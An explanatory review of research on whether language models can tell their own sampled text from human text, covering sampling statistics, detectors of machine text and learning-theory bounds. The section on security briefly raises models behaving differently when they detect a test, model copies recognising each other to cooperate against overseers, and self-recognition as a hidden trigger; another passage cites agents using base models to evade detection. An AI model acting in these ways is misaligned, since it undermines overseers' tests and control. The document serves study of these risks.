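# Can language models tell their own sampled text from human text, and why it matters

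## What would it mean for a model to tell its own text from a human's?

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes text as input and gives a probability to every possible next piece of it. To write, the program around the model picks a piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. After the first piece, the model's input therefore includes its own earlier output, along with whatever people and other programs have supplied. Researchers have asked whether that output differs measurably from human writing, whether a model can detect the difference, and whether the difference changes what the model does next. They call much of this work "self-recognition", a term that covers several quite different abilities.

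### How a model produces text

The pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words, often with the preceding space attached. The model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The chapter *Large Language Models* in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives an example with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

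The program then has to choose a token. If it always takes the most likely one, the text comes out generic and often repetitive, and the same input gives the same text every time. So most systems sample, meaning they pick each token at random with the probability the model gave it. But a real vocabulary contains many improbable tokens, and together they hold enough probability that plain sampling produces an odd word fairly often.

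Two kinds of adjustment make odd words less frequent. Temperature divides every score by a number τ before the softmax. At τ = 0.5 the probability of "all" in the example rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at τ = 0.1 it reaches 0.95, while values above 1 flatten the distribution. Truncation removes the least likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k likeliest tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to p. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) describes how all these methods improve the text but make it less diverse. Whichever method the program uses, it adds the chosen token to the input and repeats the process until the model produces a special token that ends the reply.

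Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, works differently, because the text already exists. The training program feeds the model a passage from a web page or a book, and the model gives its probabilities for the next token. The program then adjusts the network's weights (its trainable numbers) so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. After that it moves on one position, and the model's own guess plays no further part: the next prediction starts from the true text. The technical name is teacher forcing. Jurafsky and Martin compare pretraining to a guessing game named after the mathematician Claude Shannon, in which a player guesses a hidden text word by word and learns the right answer after each guess. (In Shannon's original version, from around 1950, the players guessed letters.)

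*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) concludes that nothing in pretraining rewards a model for recognising its own outputs, because the model never sees their results at that stage. Web pages do now contain some machine-written text, but it comes mostly from other, earlier models and is usually unlabelled. Once the model starts to write, its input contains its own slightly imperfect output, which it had no practice with in pretraining.

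### Surprise, entropy, log loss and perplexity

Four quantities recur throughout the literature. The surprise of a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in nats. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls toward zero. Entropy is the average surprise of the next token, weighted by the model's probabilities: H = −Σ p(w) log p(w), summed over the vocabulary. It measures how uncertain the model is at that point.

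Suppose that after "The soup was" a model allows three continuations.

| Next token | Probability | Surprise (nats) | Probability × surprise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| hot | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.347 |
| cold | 0.25 | 1.386 | 0.347 |
| salty | 0.25 | 1.386 | 0.347 |

The last column sums to an entropy of 1.04 nats. If the program samples from these probabilities without changing them, this is also the average surprise of the tokens it will pick.

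Log loss is the model's average surprise per token on a given body of text, usually human text. Pretraining reduces it. Perplexity is the exponential of log loss. For the soup example it is e^1.04, or about 2.83, as if the model were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. Perplexities from two models are hard to compare when the models split text into tokens differently.

Cao and colleagues call a model "entropy calibrated" when its entropy matches its log loss on human text. Both quantities average the model's surprise, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigns to a text. Entropy takes that average over text the model generates, while log loss takes it over text people wrote. If a model is calibrated, average surprise would not help separate its own text from human text, though some other statistic might.

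Human text can be more or less surprising to a model than the model's own text. If people write "hot" only 20% of the time and the other two words 40% each, the log loss is 1.25 nats, above the entropy of 1.04. If they write "hot" 80% of the time and the others 10% each, the log loss is 0.83 nats, below the entropy. Sampling settings also affect how surprising the model's own text is. At a temperature of 0.5, the three probabilities become 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17, and the average surprise of the sampled tokens, scored with the original probabilities, falls from 1.04 to 0.92 nats. So a difference in surprise between the model's own text and human text can come from the model's errors about what people write or from the way the program samples.

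### Base models, assistants and own text

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. A base model can be a poor assistant. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of an early model that responded to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old with another request of the same sort. Developers therefore train the base model further to produce a post-trained model. They first show it instructions with good responses and train it to predict only the response tokens. Next, they take pairs of responses in which a person or another model preferred one, and raise the probability of the preferred response. Finally, they have the model attempt problems with checkable answers, such as math problems, and reward correct attempts. The text in the first two stages may come from any source, but in the last stage the model trains on text it sampled itself.

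Post-training also introduces chat roles. Special markers divide the input into a system prompt with general instructions, the user's turns and the assistant's turns. The network processes all of this as one sequence of tokens. Nothing in the computation ensures that the model wrote the assistant's turns, and developers sometimes insert text there themselves (called a prefill).

A model's own text, or on-policy text, is text sampled from the same model that is now reading or continuing it. Off-policy text is text in the model's input that a person or another model wrote. The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, where it means the rule a system uses to choose its actions. The distinction depends on who wrote the text, not where it appears, so a reply the model wrote last week is still its own text when a user pastes it into a new question. In long tasks where a model calls other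 programs and opens files, the two kinds alternate frequently.

### Three comparisons under one name

Some studies of self-recognition compare a model's own text with human text, and others compare it with text from other models. The related field of detecting machine-written text compares any machine's text with any human's. Results from one comparison do not carry over to the others.

Testing whether a model recognizes its own text specifically requires comparing that text with other models' text. A model that can tell machine text from human text, and calls all machine text its own, would score perfectly at telling its own text from a human's but no better than chance at telling it from another model's.

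*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests covering several kinds of "awareness", shows how easily a term like "self-recognition" can be used loosely. In its self-recognition test, a model continues a 128-character opening, and its continuation is paired with the one a human wrote. The model then sees such a pair, with the texts labelled as the work of Entity 1 and Entity 2. In one task, it has to say which entity it is. In the other, it gets a new pair and has to match each text to an entity. The model can do the matching task by spotting a consistent difference between the two writers, without knowing which one it is. Even the first task compares the model's text only with human text, not with other models' text.

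Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, distinguish "true" self-recognition, which involves knowledge of one's own writing style, from "discriminability", which means noticing that two sets of texts differ or that one looks more like the human writing in the pretraining data. For example, in three of their four datasets, the model they studied wrote longer texts than the humans did, so always picking the longer text would have scored well. They trimmed the texts to equal length to remove this cue, although a tendency to write longer texts is arguably part of a writer's style.

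Ackerman and Panickssery nevertheless used human text as the contrast for much of their later work. They reasoned that assistants go through similar post-training and so come to write alike, which would make another assistant's text hard to tell apart even for a model that knew its own style. This is a fair explanation of why a model might fail the harder test, with another assistant's text as the contrast. But telling its own text from a human's still isn't evidence of self-recognition, because the model could be recognizing the style of assistants in general. They looked for that evidence in other ways, for instance by giving the same task to the base model, which has had no post-training.

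In comparisons between models, a strong model that claims the better of two texts will appear to recognize its own writing when the other text comes from a weak model. One model's text may also be easier for every model to predict. G. and Lindsey check for this by having each of five models read the text of all five, which shows whether a text is easy for all of them. Scoring also needs care, because the baseline depends on the question. *Know Thyself* (2025) tests models on texts from ten candidate authors, asking whether they wrote a given text and which of the ten did. A model that always answers "no" to the first question is right about 90% of the time, while guessing on the second is right 10% of the time.

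### Three senses of "telling"

In the simplest sense, a model can tell its own text from a human's if it answers correctly when asked whether it wrote a text, or which of two texts it wrote. This is explicit recognition, and it is measured by how often the model is right. The result depends on how the question is worded and how the developers trained the model to talk about itself, as well as on any sensitivity to the text.

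In a second sense, a model can tell its own text from a human's if its activations, the numbers each layer produces as it processes text, contain information that distinguishes the two. Researchers can test this by recording activations for both kinds of text and training a small classifier to separate them. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) does this with short news summaries and compares the classifier with a simpler method that uses only each summary's perplexity. A successful classifier shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it, because the researchers supplied the labels and trained the classifier.

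The third sense is behavioural. The model's next-token probabilities, judgements or actions vary with the source of the text, whatever the model answers when asked. "Implicit recognition" covers both this and a difference in the activations. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) scores the explicit and behavioural senses separately. "Detection" means that the model correctly reports that someone tampered with its earlier words, and "resistance" means that its continuation moves away from the inserted words and back towards what the model would normally have written.

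A network computes its outputs from its activations, so if its answers or its behaviour depend on who wrote a text, its activations must differ too. But the activations can differ without affecting either, and a model can change its behaviour and still answer no when asked whether it noticed anything. A negative result on direct questions therefore does not rule out the other two senses.

### Recognition without memory

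A person who recognises an old letter of theirs may remember writing it, but a language model has no such memory. Using a model does not change its weights, and, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, whatever it picked up during a conversation is gone when the conversation ends. (Some products store notes and paste them into later conversations, but those notes are more input.) To recognise its own text in a new conversation, a model has to rely on the text itself and whatever training has built into its weights about how it tends to write. Li and colleagues call this "amnesic authorship attribution", which relies on statistical regularities in the text rather than recall.

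Within a single conversation, the model has more evidence about whether it wrote a text, because it also has the context. While processing the user's question, it may already have formed something like a plan for its answer, and the words that follow can fit that plan or clash with it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that checking the produced text against earlier intentions is one possible mechanism of self-recognition. But the model's activations depend only on the sequence of tokens, and no token is marked as sampled by the program or typed by a person. If someone inserts exactly the words the model would have written, the model therefore has no difference to detect. When a text is pasted into a new conversation without its original question, the model has no plan to check it against, so success within a conversation is poor evidence for success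 across conversations.

### Why security researchers care

Many safety tests insert text that the model did not write into the assistant's turn and observe how the model continues. If the model can detect this, it may behave differently in the test than in use, and Wang and colleagues warn that the test could then mislead the people who rely on it. Ackerman and Panickssery worry that copies of one model might recognise each other and cooperate against their overseers, but they also suggest that a model could use the same ability to resist malicious prompts. Recognising its own text could also act as a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour without any visible cue in the prompt.

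## What statistical traces does sampling leave in text?

A person, a program or the model itself can tell sampled text from human text only if the two differ statistically. Sampling leaves several such differences, which depend on the model and the sampling settings. Text sampled from a base model with unaltered probabilities is usually less probable under that model than human writing is. Low temperature, truncation and post-training have the opposite effect, and can make a model's text far more probable under the model than a person's.

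### Untruncated text drifts away from human text

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, compared four models' perplexity on human text with their perplexity on their own long generations. GPT-2's perplexity was 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on its own, a difference of 0.95 nats per token. The other three models showed smaller gaps in the same direction. The entropy of the generated text began near the level of human writing and climbed as the text got longer.

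The usual explanation is that errors compound. After the model samples a bad token, it predicts the next one from text slightly unlike its training data. That prediction is likely to be slightly worse, and the one after it worse still.

Braverman and colleagues also derived a limit on this effect. They measure the model's error with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Here it equals the model's log loss on human text minus the entropy of that text, which is the loss a perfect model would still have. If the divergence averages ε per token, it adds up to Tε over a passage of T tokens.

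A result called Pinsker's inequality then applies to any quantity with a ceiling B: its average over human text and its average over model text differ by at most B√(2Tε). The quantity that matters here is the surprise of the whole passage. (To give it a ceiling, they mix a tiny share of uniformly random text into the model, so that no passage has a probability of zero.) With a vocabulary of M tokens the ceiling is T log M + log(1/ε). Dividing by T gives the largest possible gap per token between entropy and log loss:

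√(2ε(T+1)) × (log M + log(1/ε)/T)

The gap can grow with the square root of the length. Cao and colleagues restate the bound in a simpler form that drops the vocabulary factor and says that entropy at step t can differ from log loss by as much as ε + √(εt). If the error ε is 0.01 nats per token, the gap can reach 0.11 nats at the first token, 1.01 at the hundredth and 3.17 at the thousandth.

This bound describes the worst case and is loose. In its original form, it gives no guarantee over 1,000 tokens for a model with an error of only 0.001 nats per token, because the bound exceeds the highest entropy any model could have. It also allows drift in either direction, so researchers had to measure real models to learn that they drift upward.

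### Larger models drift almost as much

Cao and colleagues made that measurement on four families of open base models, from 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters (weights). They used 5,000 examples from each of three datasets: Wikipedia articles, stories from an online writing forum and solutions to programming contests. Each model received 128 tokens of human text, plus the story prompt or programming problem if there was one, and continued for up to 1,024 tokens. They compared the model's entropy at each step with its log loss at the same position in human text.

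Log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly, while entropy on the generated text kept rising. For the Wikipedia articles and the stories, entropy rose about as fast in large models as in small ones, even though the large models predict human text better. The larger models drifted noticeably less only on code.

Cao and colleagues plotted the calibration error (entropy minus log loss) against model size on logarithmic scales. The slope, or scaling exponent, was about −0.05 for the two prose datasets and −0.3 for code, so a model a hundred times larger would still have about 80% of the error on prose but only about 25% on code. The newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, improve somewhat faster with size, with exponents of about −0.13 on prose compared with roughly zero for the older families. Cao and colleagues suspect this is because developers now use cleaner and less varied data late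 in pretraining, but they could not check because three of the four families have no public training details.

The exact figures are less certain because full-precision models generated the text, while compressed 4-bit versions of the same models calculated the surprise. This mismatch probably adds a little to every measurement, but it is unlikely to explain a gap that keeps growing with length.

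Cao and colleagues offer a deliberately simple model to explain why size would help so little. Suppose a language model has counted the tokens in its training data. It writes normally as long as every token in its input occurred at least twice in training. Once it produces a token that occurred only once, it derails, and everything after that has higher entropy. If the chance of derailing is 0.1% at each step, about 39% of texts will have derailed by token 500. Average entropy therefore rises steadily with length, at a rate set by the chance of producing a rare token.

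How quickly more training data reduces the chance of producing a one-off token depends on how token frequencies fall off. If the frequency of the i-th most common token is proportional to 1/i^α, the chance shrinks as m^(1/α − 1), where m is the number of tokens in the training data. In prose, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and more data barely reduces the chance, because it keeps bringing in new rare words. In the code dataset, α is 1.5 and the predicted exponent is −0.33, so the chance should fall faster.

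These predictions match the measured slopes fairly well. For the stories, α is 1.11 and the predicted exponent is −0.10. But there are only three datasets, and a language model learns far more than word counts. Applying the explanation to language models requires assuming that ideas and phrasings have the same long tail as words, which is plausible but untested here.

### Temperature, truncation and instruction tuning push the other way

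Developers truncate mainly to keep out those rare tokens. But text made only of likely tokens is unusual too. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. In 20 tosses, the single most likely sequence is all heads, yet it comes up only 0.08% of the time. Each sequence with 13, 14 or 15 heads is less likely, but together these sequences make up more than 53% of results. A program that always picks the most likely token behaves like a coin that produces 20 heads on every try, which would look rigged.

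Cao and colleagues' samples from a 14-billion-parameter model continuing Wikipedia articles clearly show both kinds of failure. At about 2.5 nats per token, the text is fluent. At 0.5 nats it is a long list of storm names, and at 7.6 nats it is stray characters and scraps of web code.

Lowering the temperature moves text down this scale. Cao and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.95 to 0.8 and found that each reduction lowered entropy and raised log loss on human text. Log loss rises because the sharper distribution gives too little probability to less common things that people write. Entropy and log loss are equal at one temperature below 1, which is about the same for models of different sizes. Below that temperature, the model's text becomes less surprising than human text.

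Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, involves the same trade-off, and in the largest models it leaves entropy below log loss. The Llama 3 models are an exception. Tuning seemed to increase their calibration error, and Cao and colleagues suspect the cause is a fault in how those models' text was split into tokens.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the effect of post-training more directly. Their measure, the branching factor, is the exponential of the average entropy per token, or roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. Across the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, post-training cut it by a factor of two to five, which is 0.7 to 1.6 nats per token. The drop could be much larger at the start of a reply, for example from 12 options to 1.2. Top-p and top-k have little to remove when so few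 tokens are plausible, so the choice of sampling settings matters less for assistants than for base models. Part of the effect may come from a few stock openings, because when they gave a base model a short opening in the style of an assistant, its branching factor fell quickly too.

Yang and colleagues also found that the branching factor usually falls as the output gets longer, in base models as well as assistants. Cao and colleagues measured the opposite, with entropy rising as the text went on. The studies used different tasks, but they probably disagree because Yang and colleagues sampled with top-p at 0.9, which removes most of the rare tokens that would derail the text. Rising entropy is therefore a trace of untruncated sampling, not one to expect in ordinary chatbot output.

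### Sampling settings leave recognisable shapes

Average surprise hides much of the detail. *DMAP* (Kempton, Rozanova and colleagues, 2026) recovers more of it by recording where each token falls in the model's ranking. It orders all possible next tokens from most to least likely along a scale from 0 to 1, giving each an interval as long as its probability. In the "So long and thanks for" example, "all" covers 0 to 0.44, "the" covers 0.44 to 0.77, "your" covers 0.77 to 0.92 and "that" covers the rest. For each token in the text, the method picks a random point within that token's interval. Plotting the points for a whole text shows which parts of the distribution the writer used.

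Kempton and colleagues prove that the points spread evenly over the scale if the text was sampled from the same model with no adjustments. Each sampling method distorts this even spread differently. With top-p at 0.8, the plot is flat up to about 0.8 and then drops sharply. With top-k at 50, it is flat over roughly the first half and then slopes down, because the share of the probability held by the 50 most likely tokens varies from step to step. A low temperature tilts the plot smoothly towards the likely end.

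Human text shows a different pattern. When scored with OPT-125m, a small older model, it leans towards unlikely tokens but drops off sharply in the last 5% of the scale, where the model assigns probability to words that people hardly ever use. The drop is much weaker with newer scoring models.

The same plots can separate one model's text from another's. Kempton and colleagues took 10,000 tokens written by Llama 3.1 8B and tested whether Mistral 7B, a base model of similar size, could have produced them by plain sampling. If it had, the chance of so uneven a spread would have been below one in ten billion. One base model's text is surprising under another because its average surprisal there equals the first model's entropy plus the KL divergence between the two. So if two different models have equal entropy, each assigns higher average surprisal to the other's text than to its own.

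Such traces can also pass from one model to another through training data. Kempton and colleagues fine-tuned small base models on answers to the same instructions, written either by people or by Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1 or 0.7. Only the models trained on the temperature 0.7 answers came to favour likely tokens, even though the researchers sampled from all of the models without adjustment. Developers often train assistants on text from other assistants, so this could be one source of the low entropy of post-trained models.

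### Detectors that measure surprise

Detectors of machine-written text usually don't have access to the model that wrote it, so they score the text with another model. DetectGPT, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes small random changes to a passage and checks how much its probability falls. The idea is that sampling favors likely words, so most changes make machine-written text less likely, while changes to human text can make it more or less likely. A later version, Fast-DetectGPT, replaces these random changes with a faster calculation.

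Binoculars (Hans et al., 2024) uses two related models. It divides the text's surprise under one model by the average surprise that model would assign to tokens sampled from the other. This corrects for context, since a rare word means little where almost any word would be surprising. If the two models were identical, the divisor would be the entropy. In the soup example from the previous section, the entropy is 1.04 nats, so "hot" scores 0.693/1.04, or 0.67, and "cold" scores 1.33. A low average over the passage suggests that a machine wrote it.

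Both detectors assume that machines choose more predictable words than people do, but whether they do depends on the sampling settings. Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, tested how much the settings matter. They used the base model Llama-3.2-3B to generate counterparts to 2,000 human texts in English under 37 settings. To give the detectors the best chance, they ran the detectors with the same model and its instruction-tuned version. The table below shows some of the results. AUROC is the chance that the detector rates a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens that the text already contains.

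| Source of the text | Average perplexity | Binoculars AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human writers | 14.3 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.993 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 11.1 | 0.945 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 612 | 0.020 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 10.4 | 0.973 |
| Top-k 50 | 16.0 | 0.954 |
| Top-k 1,000 | 73.7 | 0.636 |
| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 108 | 0.071 |

At temperature 1.1, Binoculars has an AUROC of 0.02, which means that it separates human and machine text almost perfectly but labels them the wrong way round. It classifies more surprising text as human, and the model's text is much more surprising than human text. A second threshold to flag text that is too surprising would fix this. Top-k sampling at 1,000 is a more serious problem for the detector because the scores of human and machine text overlap heavily.

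At temperature 1 with no truncation, the model's text had an average perplexity of 38.1, about 2.7 times the human figure. For GPT-2, six years earlier, Braverman and colleagues had found a ratio of 2.6. (The closeness is partly luck, since a few wild texts can shift these averages a good deal.)

Dubois and colleagues also trained a classifier on labelled examples. A classifier trained on text from a single setting often failed on others, while one trained on a mixture of all 37 settings was at least 95% accurate on each. But when they replaced the human news articles in the test with articles from a different source, accuracy fell to 72% on average. The classifier had learned more about one collection of human writing than about how machine text differs from human text in general.

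Kempton and colleagues found that several of the best-known papers on detection, including those that introduced DetectGPT and Binoculars, reported results for plain sampling when truncation was switched on, because a widely used software library applied top-k sampling with k = 50 by default. They repeated the tests with three detectors, three recent base models and three datasets. With top-k at 50, Binoculars scored between 0.75 and 0.95. With top-k off, it scored between 0.33 and 0.49, and all three detectors scored below 0.5 on every combination of model and dataset. Much of the early success in detecting base-model text therefore came from truncation.

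### Base-model text and assistant text

Two of the best-known commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, are neural networks trained on large collections of human and machine text. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, tested both on continuations of single sentences taken from human and machine-written passages. When Llama-3-8B's base model continued a human sentence, GPTZero gave an average probability of 96.7% that a person had written the result, and Pangram gave 98.8%. For the instruction-tuned version, the averages were 30.3% and 17.1%. Qwen3-8B showed a similar gap.

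The gap has since narrowed a little. In *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (2026), a newer version of Pangram labelled 10 of 30 continuations by the Llama base model and 14 of 30 by the Qwen base model as wholly or partly machine-written. It detected larger base models less often.

Xu and colleagues conclude that these detectors respond more to the marks of instruction tuning than to anything common to all machine text. That seems right, and it would make sense if the makers trained them mainly on the output of assistants, which is the text their customers worry about. But base-model text may still have traces of its own. Xu and colleagues sampled with top-p at 0.95, one of the settings at which Dubois and colleagues found the variety of a model's vocabulary closest to that of human writers. Plain sampling makes text too surprising and heavy truncation makes it too predictable.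 At such a setting the two effects roughly cancel, so a detector has to rely on subtler traces.

### How much evidence a passage contains

Subtle differences can still add up across many tokens. Suppose a passage comes from either source A or source B, and a judge knows the exact probability each source gives to every next token. For each token, the judge subtracts the logarithm of B's probability from the logarithm of A's, then adds up the results. The total is the log-likelihood ratio, and no other score computed from the passage separates the two sources better.

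If A wrote the passage, each token raises the log-odds in favour of A by the KL divergence between A and B, on average. If that divergence is 0.02 nats, a typical token is only about 2% more probable under A than under B, which is too small a difference to notice in a single sentence. But over 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, the expected total is 4 nats. A judge who began with no preference would then put the odds at about 55 to 1 (e^4) in favour of A.

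Individual passages vary around that average. If the differences at each token are small and roughly independent, the variance of the total is about twice its mean, which gives the error rates in the last column.

| Length in tokens | Expected total (nats) | Odds for the true source | Passages that point to the wrong source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 24% |
| 200 | 4 | 55 to 1 | 8% |
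| 500 | 10 | 22,000 to 1 | 1% |

This judge can succeed even when average surprise is no help. The model in the earlier example gives "hot", "cold" and "salty" probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If people write them 50%, 40% and 10% of the time, the model's log loss on human text is 1.04 nats, the same as its entropy, so it is perfectly calibrated and perplexity can't separate the two sources. But the KL divergence of the human distribution from the model's is 0.096 nats, so a judge who knows both sets of probabilities would expect to gain 4 nats of evidence from about 42 human choices.

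Some detectors now try to approximate both sides of the ratio, although no real detector knows the probabilities behind human writing. *SPADE* (Jiang, Schwab and Li, 2026) keeps the weights of an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model fixed and trains two "soft prompts", strings of numbers placed before the text where a written instruction would normally go. One makes machine text more probable to the model, and the other does the same for human text. The detector's score for a passage is the difference between its log probabilities under the two prompts.

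On two collections of text that Jiang and colleagues had not used for training, this detector reached AUROCs of 0.977 and 0.957. Binoculars reached 0.732 and 0.719 with the same underlying model, but 0.860 and 0.895 with an older one, so its performance depends heavily on the underlying model. Length also mattered, as the arithmetic above suggests. When Jiang and colleagues cut one set of texts to 75 tokens, Binoculars fell to 0.787, while their own detector still reached 0.982. Such a high figure on such short texts implies that assistants' text differs from people's by much more than 0.02 nats per token. However, Jiang and colleagues trained only on assistants' text, and their detector does less well on text from base models.

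All these detectors can use a second model or a set of labelled examples for comparison. A base model reading its own output has only one set of probabilities, which serves as both its record of how it writes and its best estimate of how people write.

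## Could a perfect text predictor recognise its own samples?

There is a mathematical argument that a good enough predictor cannot recognise its own samples. The intuition is that a base model would need a better estimate of how people write than its own predictions to tell its samples from human text. If the network contained a better estimate, pretraining should already have made the model predict with it.

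A perfect predictor would give each token exactly the probability with which it follows the context in real text. If people write "cold" after "The soup was" 40% of the time, it would give "cold" a probability of 0.4, so it would still guess some tokens wrong. Its samples would have the same distribution as real text. The log-likelihood ratio between the two would be zero at every token, and no test could tell them apart better than chance, however long the passage.

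Human writing arguably has no exact probabilities of this kind, because most long openings occur only once. *Defensive Generation* (2026) avoids this problem because it doesn't assume a true distribution and requires only that no feasible computation can tell the model's output from the data. The results below do assume a true distribution, and they concern models that approximate it closely but not exactly.

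### A detector can become a better predictor

The simplest version of the argument comes from *Why GANs are overkill for NLP* (Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai, 2022). In a GAN (generative adversarial network), one network, the distinguisher, is trained to tell real examples from the output of another, the generator, which is trained to make that output hard to tell apart. The method worked well for images but was never widely adopted for text. The paper argues that ordinary training on log loss achieves the same goal more directly.

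A distinguisher's advantage, α, is the share of the model's samples it flags minus the share of real examples it flags. If half of the examples are real, the distinguisher is right with probability 1/2 + α/2, so an advantage of 0.2 means 60% accuracy.

In the calibrated soup example, the model gives "hot", "cold" and "salty" probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, while humans use them 50%, 40% and 10% of the time. A distinguisher that flags "salty" has an advantage of 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15. The model improves if we multiply the probability of "salty" by e^−0.15, or 0.86, and rescale so that the three add up to 1. The probabilities become 0.52, 0.26 and 0.22, and the log loss on human text falls from 1.040 to 1.019 nats.

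The same step works with any distinguisher. It lowers the log-probability of each flagged token in human text by α nats, but the rescaling raises the log-probability of every token by at least α times the share of the model's samples that the distinguisher flags, minus α²/2. After subtracting the average loss on human text, the improvement is at least α × α − α²/2 = α²/2, which is 0.011 nats in the example (the actual improvement was 0.020).

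Repeating the step eventually brings "salty" down to 10%, with "hot" at 60% and "cold" at 30%. The original distinguisher is now useless, but one that flags "hot" has an advantage of 0.1, so the model can improve again.

Braverman and colleagues proved a related result in 2019 for numerical properties of a text, including its surprise. It implies that a model whose entropy drifts upward could be corrected to predict human text better. When they applied such a correction to an LSTM, an older type of network, the perplexity of its generated text fell by around 20 points.

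Bakhtin, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text*, tried the idea by training classifiers to tell real text from a model's continuations of 20 or 40 tokens, then using the classifiers' scores to reweight the continuations. The combined system had lower perplexity on two large datasets, and human raters preferred its text.

If a stronger model predicts human text with lower loss than a weaker one, comparing the probabilities the two models assign to a passage gives a way to tell the weaker model's samples from human text. A stronger model with access to the weaker model's probabilities could therefore pick out the weaker model's text, even if the weaker model could not.

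### From single tokens to passages

A single token rarely shows whether a human or a model wrote a text, so a useful theory has to cover tests on whole passages. Cao and Vempala (2025) give such a theory in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*. (This is a different Cao from the one who studied entropy calibration.) The paper defines a next-k-token distinguisher as a function d that takes everything before position i in a document, plus the k tokens starting at i, and outputs 1 for "suspicious" or 0 otherwise.

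To find its advantage, take a real document, stop at position i and let the model write the next k tokens. Then compare how often d flags the model's continuation with how often it flags the real one:

α = average of [P(d = 1 on the model's k tokens) − P(d = 1 on the real k tokens)]

The average runs over real documents and over all n positions in each. The text before position i is always real.

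Their boosting lemma states that if a distinguisher has advantage α, there is a reweighted model q′ with

KL(p‖q′) ≤ KL(p‖q) − α²n/4k

Here p is the distribution of training documents, q is the original model, and KL is the divergence over a whole document of n tokens. Log loss per token falls by at least α²/4k.

The proof follows the soup example, except that windows of k tokens overlap, so it cannot reweight all of them at once. Instead, it sorts the windows by starting position into k sets of non-overlapping windows, picks the set where the distinguisher does best, and multiplies the probability of every flagged window in that set by e^−α. Each set holds only about n/k windows, so the improvement per token shrinks as k grows.

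### Recognisable text can cost very little loss

For an advantage of 0.2 over 50 tokens, the guaranteed improvement is 0.04/200, or 0.0002 nats per token. That would lower the average perplexity of the human texts that Dubois and colleagues used from 14.32 to 14.317. So a model can be extremely close to its best possible loss and still write passages that a 50-token test classifies correctly 60% of the time. The test does better with more text. A majority vote over 21 such passages would be right about 83% of the time, if they were independent and the test made both kinds of error equally often.

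Cao and Vempala also prove a bound in the other direction, from divergence to advantage:

α ≤ √(k × KL(p‖q) / 2n)

At any given prefix, the advantage is at most the largest difference between the model's probability for a set of k-token continuations and that set's probability in real text. By Pinsker's inequality, this difference is at most the square root of half the divergence over those k tokens. On average, that divergence is at most k times the divergence per token, KL/n, which gives the formula. An advantage of α therefore requires a divergence of at least 2α²/k nats per token.

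| Window (tokens) | Advantage | Accuracy | Minimum divergence (nats per token) | Guaranteed improvement (nats per token) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.2 | 60% | 0.0016 | 0.0002 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 75% | 0.01 | 0.00125 |
| 500 | 0.2 | 60% | 0.00016 | 0.00002 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 75% | 0.001 | 0.000125 |

If a model is within 0.0016 nats per token of the true distribution, no 50-token test can exceed an advantage of 0.2. The bound is not quite tight, since the ideal judge described earlier would need about 0.0026 nats per token to reach that advantage. Nobody knows the true entropy of human text, so nobody can say how far today's models are from these thresholds.

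### What the main theorem guarantees

The boosting lemma requires someone to have found a distinguisher. Cao and Vempala remove this requirement with a procedure they call self-boosting. The procedure is to train a model of one size to the lowest loss that size allows, do the same with a slightly larger model, and keep the smaller one if the loss falls by less than ε²/4k. No distinguisher within a chosen size limit can then have an advantage above ε against the smaller model. Otherwise, building that distinguisher into the smaller model would produce a network that fits within the larger size and has a loss at least ε²/4k lower.

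The loss can fall by that much only a limited number of times before it reaches its floor. If we choose the starting size at random from a large enough range, the first pair of models is enough with at least 90% probability.

The resulting theorem covers recurrent neural networks, which read text one token at a time and carry a fixed number of values forward as memory. According to the theorem, minimising next-token loss yields a model whose k-token continuations of real prefixes are ε-indistinguishable from the training documents to any recurrent-network distinguisher of size at most ℓ and bounded running time. The model's size is on the order of (k²/ε⁴)(ℓ + k), regardless of document length.

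The theorem leaves open whether a model can recognise its own text. With k = 50 and ε = 0.2, the factor k²/ε⁴ is about 1.6 million, so, ignoring constants, the model has to be more than a million times larger than the distinguishers the theorem covers. A model that uses its whole network to judge a passage is far too large for the theorem to apply.

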